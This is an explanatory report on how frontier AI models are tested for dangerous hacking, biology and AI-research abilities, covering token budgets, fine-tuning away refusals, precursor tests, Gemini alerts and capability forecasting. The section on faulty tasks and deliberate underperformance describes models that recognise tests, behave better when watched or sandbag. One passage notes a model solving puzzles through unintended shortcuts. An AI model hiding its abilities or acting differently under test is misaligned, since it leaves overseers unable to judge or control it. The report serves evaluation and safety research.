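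| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
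| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains were small for different reasons. On the two programming benchmarks, evaluators already used large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues less than doubled them. On HealthBench, they multiplied the budget by more than 600 and saw almost no gain. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit. If so, budget limits distort hacking scores more than scores on written questions about medicine or biology. On AISI's own hacking puzzles, the success rates of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens.

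Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on less than 30 million tokens. A token limit can therefore lower a model's measured time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for the model to complete it at a given success rate. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

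Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, a larger gap than the invented one at the start of this section. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI found a doubling every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget. A developer that set its threshold at 14 hours and tested only at that budget would expect to reach the threshold in six to eight months, even though its model had already reached it. The developer would also underestimate the speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. At the larger budget, the time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days.

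The 14-hour figure calls for some caution because it probably relies on extrapolation. In May 2026, the longest task in this set of tests took a human 12 hours. AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so a bigger token budget on these tests can't reveal much more about what either model can do.

Such tests may also be too generous. In half of the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, and in all of the hacking tests, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The scoring also counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A person who asks a model for advice on an unfamiliar experiment has no answer key and may keep the wrong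 answer. A hacker, however, usually knows when an exploit has worked, so this objection is weaker for the tests where budgets matter most.

### Refusals and worst-case fine-tuning

A model that refuses to answer scores zero, just like a model that doesn't know the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists telling the two apart among the conditions for comparing models reliably. On one OpenAI test, a set of long-form questions about how someone might create a biological threat, the version of gpt-oss prepared for release scored zero because it always refused. After further training, the same model scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

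Wallace and colleagues used a short round of reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it during training for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its score on a general science benchmark.

They then fine-tuned it to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who understands the training methods and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles and kept a harder, professional-level set for the final test.

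In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused requests and partly because it had a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it also did worse than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold.

The training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such general skills, and training on a few hundred puzzles added little. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

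According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from this evidence that even the fine-tuned model had not reached the High threshold in either area. OpenAI then released the weights.

This is a much better test for such a release than measuring how often the public version refuses, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. But it doesn't establish the most the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and contained no examples of unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffolds were simple. They also acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous biology texts that were filtered out of the original training. Any mistake OpenAI made when it judged o3 also carries over to the comparison with o3.

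When a model's weights stay secret, most users can't fine-tune it freely, so the same test overstates what they could do. It instead shows what someone who stole the weights could do. Barnett and Thiergart see an advantage for testers here, because testers can work with versions of the model that attackers don't have. Testers lose that advantage as soon as someone steals the weights.

### Faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance

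Some failures are caused by flaws in the test. If a fifth of the tasks have wrong answer keys or missing files, a perfect model scores 80% and never triggers an alert set at 85%. METR removed flawed tasks when it updated its time-horizon measurements in January 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*. A time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long conversations can also stop a model early, making its results appear to level off. AISI analyses the transcripts of its agent tests, which can show whether a model got stuck or ran out of time.

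A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR (2026) reports that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and can choose to behave better. In a test of dangerous abilities, the worry is that a model will sandbag, or deliberately perform below its real ability. It could score low on a hacking test and still be able to use its full skill later.

Researchers can't easily study hidden ability in ordinary models, because they don't know how much of it a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by training models to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with what the models could do when given it.

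Fine-tuning worked well as long as the researchers had good demonstrations. On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing a program, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, even some the researchers had locked with a different password. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the full level no matter how many there were.

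That last result is a problem for testing models that surpass people, because nobody can demonstrate a skill that no human has. Reinforcement learning partly solves this, since it needs only a way to recognise a good answer. In these experiments, it recovered most of the hidden ability as long as the model started from reasonable attempts. It suits hacking better than biology, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, while checking a new laboratory procedure may take weeks of physical work.

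*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a later experiment in which one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently did. The same training sometimes also improved the honest models, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for a threshold decision, because a developer worried about stolen weights needs to know the higher score whatever its cause. The study recommends that developers train on examples from the evaluation task itself to remove possible sandbagging.

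In both experiments, people had used ordinary fine-tuning to make the models underperform. If a model came to hide its abilities without anyone intending it, they might be harder to bring out. To assess misuse, testers only have to bring out a model's abilities better than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart add, however, that a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

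### What a test report should disclose

A reader who sees only that a model scored 30% can't tell whether the model is weak or the testers stopped too early. Small shortcomings in the test setup compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an illustration in which nine separate choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting, each preserve 95% of a model's ability. Together they preserve only 63%, or 39% if each preserves 90%. In practice the choices aren't independent, and a strong one can partly make up for a weak one.

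Published research often omits details of how models were tested. Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Of the papers they audited in full text, only 18% gave the date of the test, and of those about models with a reasoning mode, only 21% disclosed whether it was on. These are academic papers, not developers' safety reports, but anyone who relies on them will probably underestimate how close models are to a threshold.

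In a useful report, testers give the exact version of the model, the date and the settings, and describe the tools and the scaffold. They state whether they used the public version or one trained not to refuse, how many attempts the model had at each task, whether it received feedback and how they picked the answer that counted. If they fine-tuned the model, they also state roughly what data and how much computing they used. Some details may have to stay private. Wallace and colleagues, for example, described their training only in outline and did not release the resulting weights, to avoid helping anyone repeat it.

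AISI wants evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores at different budgets rather than a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a minimum for what the model can do. Many evaluators report the score at which the curve levels off, but METR (2026) warns that some curves may never level off. For readers who care about cost, joelbkr's blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* suggests stopping once the model has spent more than a human would charge for the same task. That limit is sensible for a business but unsuitable for judging whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold, because an attacker may be unable to hire the human at any price.

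METR also describes the reverse approach of fixing a target score and reporting what it costs to reach it. Irregular proposes a similar measure, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per attempt and a 5% success rate, each success costs $200, which an analyst can compare directly with what the criminals in a risk model could spend. If the AI model never succeeds, the calculation gives no cost, and the reader learns only how much the testers spent before they stopped.

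## Which tests give warning before the threshold is reached?

To get a warning before a model reaches a threshold, a developer has to test for easier precursor abilities. A test of the dangerous ability itself can only show that the model has already crossed the threshold, however well testers elicit the model. Google DeepMind (2024) called tests for precursor abilities "early warning evaluations" in its May 2024 framework, and planned to run them often enough to have notice before a model reached a Critical Capability Level.

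### From real attacks to a set of puzzles

A developer can find precursors by working backwards from the harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company did this for hacking. The researchers studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and split each into seven phases. With one or two experts per attack, they estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. They also identified four skills that such attacks require: researching the target, writing attack software, using existing tools and staying hidden.

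With an outside partner, they then wrote 50 puzzles that test these skills, including 12 hard ones at the level of an experienced professional. A typical puzzle covers a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known software flaw. The model gets 10 to 200 attempts at each puzzle, and the puzzle counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

Puzzles like these take little effort to repeat on each new version of a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a screen that takes even less effort, for updated versions of models the company has already assessed. The company looks at the new version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may run shortened early-warning tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers,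 also starts with tests of general ability that need few resources, and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones.

The developer also has to decide which result counts as a warning. In February 2025, Google DeepMind defined its alert threshold as the point at which a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The right threshold therefore depends on how fast models improve as well as the level at which they become dangerous. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. That assumption fails if one of them improves by more than the safety margin between the alert threshold and the critical level.

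Under the 2026 framework, an alert threshold may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. This lets the company consider evidence that tests miss, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether a model has reached the threshold.

### Ruling a capability out or showing that it is present

A precursor test gives much stronger evidence when a model fails it than when it passes. A model that knows little virology can't guide someone through making a virus, but extensive knowledge doesn't guarantee that it can. Google DeepMind makes this point about its multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, which cover knowledge that an attacker needs but that isn't enough to cause harm.

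A low score on a rule-out test is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Testers need a rule-in test to show that the model has the ability, and this test must resemble the harm much more closely. For example, they might have the model attack a realistic network from start to finish, or have people do laboratory work with its help.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass a certain rule-out test 95% of the time, and a model without it 30%. If the new model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls from 10% to 0.8%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 26%.

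Now suppose models have improved, and even those without the dangerous ability pass 95% of the time. A pass then leaves the developer's estimate at 10%, where it started. The test is saturated, which means nearly every new model passes and the result no longer helps the developer judge whether a model has the ability.

The developer can then write harder tests, ask experts to weigh all the evidence, or pay for a study with human participants. It can also act as if the model had the ability, as Anthropic did in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the level of help with weapons that its third tier of safeguards was designed to address, so it released the model with those safeguards. Google DeepMind has a similar rule. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it says so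 and adds safeguards.

This rule prevents a developer from treating missing evidence as a sign of safety. But "cannot rule out" covers both a model just short of the threshold and one well past it, so the phrase is little help in estimating how much time remains.

### The Gemini alerts

Google DeepMind's results since 2025 show how alerts work over several generations of models.

| Model | Hacking | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
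|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert, critical level ruled out | No alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert, critical level ruled out | Alert, critical level ruled out only after further analysis |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert, critical level ruled out | No alert under revised criteria |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Alert, critical level ruled out | No alert |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Approach to critical level not ruled out | Approach to critical level not ruled out for biology |

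Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the tests in use at the time of the first hacking alert. They included three general collections of hacking puzzles, ranging from undergraduate to professional level. Google DeepMind has since retired these collections because they add little to the results of its own 50 puzzles.

Those puzzles are close to saturation too. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved them properly, so Google DeepMind counted both. The company had expected the puzzles to saturate and had already commissioned 13 harder challenges, each a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the company concluded that the model was still below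 the critical level.

A score of zero out of 13 is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about the critical level, which concerns how much the model helps human attackers. A model that completed nine tenths of every attack would also score zero, and a skilled person might easily complete the rest. An all-or-nothing score also gives no warning as a model improves from completing a tenth of an attack to completing nine tenths.

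Weapons alerts from before and after September 2025 can't be read as a trend, because Google DeepMind revised its framework that month to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro fell below the new alert threshold even though it did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions about cloning DNA. The revision may well have been right, since experts found that the model mostly saved time and rarely gave enough detail to act on. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place anyway, which limits the damage if the new criteria are too lenient.

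In October 2026, thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quoted Google DeepMind's statement that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for hacking and biology. The hacking alert had come at least eleven months earlier, but the model the company tested in February had set off no alert for biology. The company's assumption covered only the period until the next regular tests, so the October result doesn't contradict it. Still, biology went from no alert to a possible approach to the critical level in only eight months.

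### Counting the steps of an attack

AISI's test The Last Ones is a simulated network attack divided into 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI counts how many steps the model completes, which avoids the weakness of all-or-nothing scoring.

With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI recorded 6 completions in 10 attempts. Counting only finished attacks would have given zero for every model before April, although the average number of steps completed had been rising since 2024.

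The increase from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is weak evidence of progress, because luck could explain the whole difference. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The more important finding is that the model can finish the attack at all, which is a rule-in result.

That result comes from a network with no defenders to notice an intruder and respond, so it doesn't show that the model could take over a well-protected company. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 22 of them isn't necessarily two thirds of the way to finishing. One hard step near the end can stop several generations of models, and a single improvement may then let a model complete the rest.

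### When a good score doesn't help anyone

In biology, a high benchmark score can overstate the danger. AI models have outperformed experts on questions about laboratory procedures, including those in troubleshooting tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test. But professionals write the questions in these tests, whereas a beginner using a model has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand.

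*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether the benchmark results carry over to the laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned which group had done better, and independent judges assessed the results. The few earlier hands-on studies were mostly short or had ten participants or fewer.

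In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it.

With so few successes, the trial can't show that AI made no difference. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates, so the models could have cut participants' chances to a fifth or nearly tripled them. Hong and colleagues also pooled results from the individual tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. An increase at the top of that interval, at one stage of a risk model, could easily take an AI system past a threshold.

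The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. If the models had turned most novices into competent virologists, as their benchmark scores might suggest, far more than four people would have finished. A developer that relied on those scores alone would have raised a false alarm about novices. The models may help trained users more. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro found that it could save trained users time, but that it gave less trained users little help and sometimes made things worse.

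Laboratory trials are also slow, and developers have usually released stronger models by the time one ends. In one trial, participants used models from mid-2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered early results from a similar trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which participants had used the previous Gemini model. Such trials are still the best way to check whether a benchmark predicts real uplift.

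### Signs that AI is automating AI research

Google DeepMind watches for the automation of AI research using RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. DeepMind leaves out two tasks that require internet access. A score of 1 matches a human-written solution. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.04 on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Yet both models remained below the alert threshold.

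RE-Bench leaves out many things that researchers do, so Google DeepMind treats it as a rule-out test, reasoning that a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. But models already beat the human solution on RE-Bench, so it won't serve that purpose for much longer.

A developer can also check how much AI is speeding up its own research. This is useful evidence because, as Google DeepMind's framework points out, outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than the company does. The contents page of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists two such findings: AI has not significantly accelerated research from end to end, and it is automating some components while people remain involved.

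Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error shared by those models could distort the whole series.

Anthropic's capability threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, which the index does not measure. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, the rest took as long as before, and the tasks had to follow one another, the research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half the time. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise the work Claude leads and experiments still wait for computing power. It could also be larger if AI lets the company try many more ideas at once. The index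 is useful as an early warning because it can rise sharply before anyone can measure a change in the pace of progress, but nobody yet knows which share corresponds to a doubling.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. A response the model gives once in ten million requests will probably never appear in the test but will appear many times after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to predict such responses from a small sample.

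Testers measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on any one attempt. They can measure a tiny probability without making millions of attempts. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so testers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful answer to get the probability of that answer.

The danger comes mainly from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Extreme-value theory describes how the maximum of a sample grows with the sample's size. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). The theory suggests that the highest score among *n* requests rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of *n*. They fit this line to the highest scores in the test sample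 and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests:

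| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would have at most a 10% chance of seeing any harmful answer, and could easily conclude that the model was safe. In Jones and colleagues' experiments on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, the forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had tested.

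The method assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary users, whose past requests a developer can sample, but much less so for attackers who search for a wording that works. Jones and colleagues note that testers could instead search for harmful requests, which requires different assumptions, and suggest weighing the two approaches against each other. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability after release, so that a developer can estimate how much longer the model can stay in service at low risk.

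These forecasts apply to one finished model. A developer can use them to learn in advance that its safeguards will fail as use grows, but not to predict what its next model will be able to do.

### Gaps between the tests

A developer with several tests has to decide how to spread them over easier and harder abilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this choice mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that an AI model fails every test above its true level. Tests below that level may fail to detect what the AI model can do. The testers' estimate is the highest level they detect, so it can be too low but never too high.

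If the tests have a constant sensitivity *k*, and a model has gone a distance *d* past a threshold, the chance that testers have noticed is

1 − exp(−*k* × *d*)

If sensitivity varies along the scale, the area under the sensitivity curve between the threshold and the model's true level replaces *k* × *d*.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and models that advance by one unit per period. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, and their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a period on average. The less sensitive tests take a period and a half on average and miss the crossing altogether in just under 10% of cases.

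Next, they suppose that the evaluators have had no time to write good tests for abilities above level 6, so sensitivity falls to 0.1 above that level. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% with the more sensitive tests and 40% with the others. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Putting all the effort into the hardest tests doesn't solve the problem either. The evaluators may eventually detect the crossing, but about one period later, and until then they badly underestimate the models' abilities.

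The same formula applies to an alert threshold. If it lies one unit below the capability threshold, the chance that the alert comes before the model reaches the capability threshold is 86% with a sensitivity of 2 and 39% with a sensitivity of 0.5. An alert threshold therefore gives little protection unless the developer also has good tests for the range just above it. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's hacking tests had a gap in that range. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard puzzles but completed none of the full attacks, so a model could have improved a great deal without changing either score by much.

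These numbers are invented, and real dangers don't lie on a single scale. Bova and colleagues also leave out false alarms, so their calculations can't show when more testing stops being worthwhile. But their advice to divide effort between tests near the current frontier and harder ones doesn't depend on the exact figures.

They also describe failures that better tests would not prevent. Under deadline pressure, a company may dismiss a first warning as a false positive and then look for tests that justify the dismissal. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but outsiders can't tell such a correction from a convenient dismissal unless the company publishes both thresholds and the evidence for the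 change.

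## Can a model's abilities be predicted before it is trained?

Early-warning tests can begin only once a model exists. A forecast made before training would give the longest lead time, since the developer could change the design or build safeguards while the model trains. Before training, developers can predict a model's final loss very well, but they are much worse at predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do.

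### Loss falls along a curve

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, and the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

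When developers train models in the same way but with more compute, the loss falls along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the training compute and *E* is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model reliably predict the name a novelist will choose for a new character. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same factor every time compute grows tenfold.

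Suppose a developer trains three small models and gets the losses in the first three rows of this table. The numbers are invented.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | measured |
| 10 | 1.40 | measured |
| 100 | 1.24 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | predicted |
| 1,000,000 | 0.86 | predicted |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.20 and the next by 0.16, which is 80% as much. If every further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 80% as much as the one before, all the reductions add up to 0.20 / (1 − 0.80), or 1.00. The loss can therefore never fall below 0.60, which is *E*. The other two constants are *a* = 1.00 and *b* = 0.097. After six tenfold increases, the predicted loss is 0.60 + 0.80⁶, or 0.86.

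Long extrapolations magnify small errors. If the third run had come out at 1.25 instead of 1.24, the same calculation would give a floor of 0.80 and a predicted loss of 0.94 for the largest model. Developers therefore fit the curve to many runs, and some use a more detailed version. As Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) write in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, it is common to separate the number of parameters *N* from the number of training tokens *D*:

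*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*

Compute is then roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. A developer can also use this version to decide how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. Each curve holds only for one way of training. A better algorithm or different data shifts the curve, so the developer has to run the small models again.

### What OpenAI foresaw about GPT-4

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company fitted a curve of this kind to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

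OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It found that the average of −ln(pass rate) roughly follows a power law in compute, although the pass rate itself does not. Low pass rates can therefore be used to predict higher ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, which gives a value of 4.6, and a model with ten times the compute solves it in 10%, which gives 2.3. If each further tenfold increase in compute also halves the value, the next two models will solve the problem in 32% and 56% of attempts.

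The calculation fails if the pass rate is zero, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore fitted the law only to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The exercises OpenAI left out are the most relevant to dangerous capabilities, because a threshold usually describes something that current models can't do at all. A developer therefore has no pass rate to extrapolate from.

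OpenAI acknowledged in the report that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was the task of judging whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better.

### When a smooth curve looks like a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which larger models had an ability that smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a developer's next model could cross the threshold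 even if its current model fails every test for them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in measured ability are created by the way answers are scored. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 70% of the time answers correctly in 3% of cases. With 90% accuracy per token it answers correctly 35% of the time, and with 99% accuracy, 90% of the time. Accuracy per token can improve steadily while the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

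Scoring arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one turned the jump into a gradual slope. Testing with many more questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under only two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one for multiple-choice questions.

These results support scoring an attack step by step, as AISI does, but real-world damage can still jump suddenly. If an attack works only when all ten of its steps succeed, the damage rises as suddenly as the score on an exact-match test.

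Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for another reason, which Schaeffer and a larger group studied in 2024 with five families of models and twelve benchmarks. A model picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability. As it improves, it gives the right option a higher probability, and this follows compute quite closely. But its choice also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which can rise too. For example, the right option might go from 2% to 10% while a wrong one goes from 1% to 12%, with the remaining probability on text that isn't among the options. The model would then switch to the wrong answer even though it had become better at predicting the right one. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

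*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that scoring rules don't fully explain sudden gains in ability. The researchers trained models of several sizes on the same data with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Models with the same loss did about equally well on tests, whatever their size. On some tests, models stayed at the level of random guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used scores that can show gradual improvement.

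The dispute over sudden jumps in ability has narrowed as a result. Many jumps disappear under finer scoring, and those that remain seem to depend more on a model's loss than on its size. But a developer can use loss to predict an ability only if it knows beforehand the loss at which the ability appears, and it can't learn that from models that still guess at random.

### Predicting a hard test from easy ones

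Ruan and colleagues used about 100 published models to predict complex abilities without the cost of training a series of their own. Such models are hard to compare by compute, because some developers get much more ability out of the same amount. Ruan and colleagues assumed that all the models share a few underlying abilities, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

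To find the abilities, they took the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which gave extra weight to reasoning and to programming, raised this to about 97%.

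Within each family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The last step connects the abilities to the test a developer cares about. If *s* is the score on that test, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and *S*₁ to *S*₃ are a model's three abilities, then

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *α* + *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃

The left side is the log-odds of success. Suppose only general ability matters, with *α* = −5 and *β*₁ = 2. Models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then score 0.7%, 5%, 27% and 73%. The scores seem to rise suddenly when charted, but the log-odds are −5, −3, −1 and 1, which form a straight line. Extending the line from the two weakest models would have predicted the scores of the other two.

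Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted where several supposedly emergent abilities would rise in larger models, using only results from models weaker than a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They also predicted how much step-by-step reasoning would help stronger models. They predicted GPT-4's results on tests of agents from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5, and found that programming ability mattered most. They report that testing 10 to 20 well-chosen models is enough for such a forecast.

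The GPT-4 result was only partly a forecast. The relationship between abilities and agent scores came from weaker models, but GPT-4's own abilities came from its scores on standard tests, which nobody could have known before OpenAI trained it. The method can save a developer an expensive agent test once the model exists. To predict an untrained model's agent score, the developer must also estimate its abilities from planned compute, and a small error in that estimate can cause a large error in the predicted score. In the invented example, a model with an estimated ability of 2.5 should score 50%. If its true ability is half a point lower or higher, it should score 27% or 73%.

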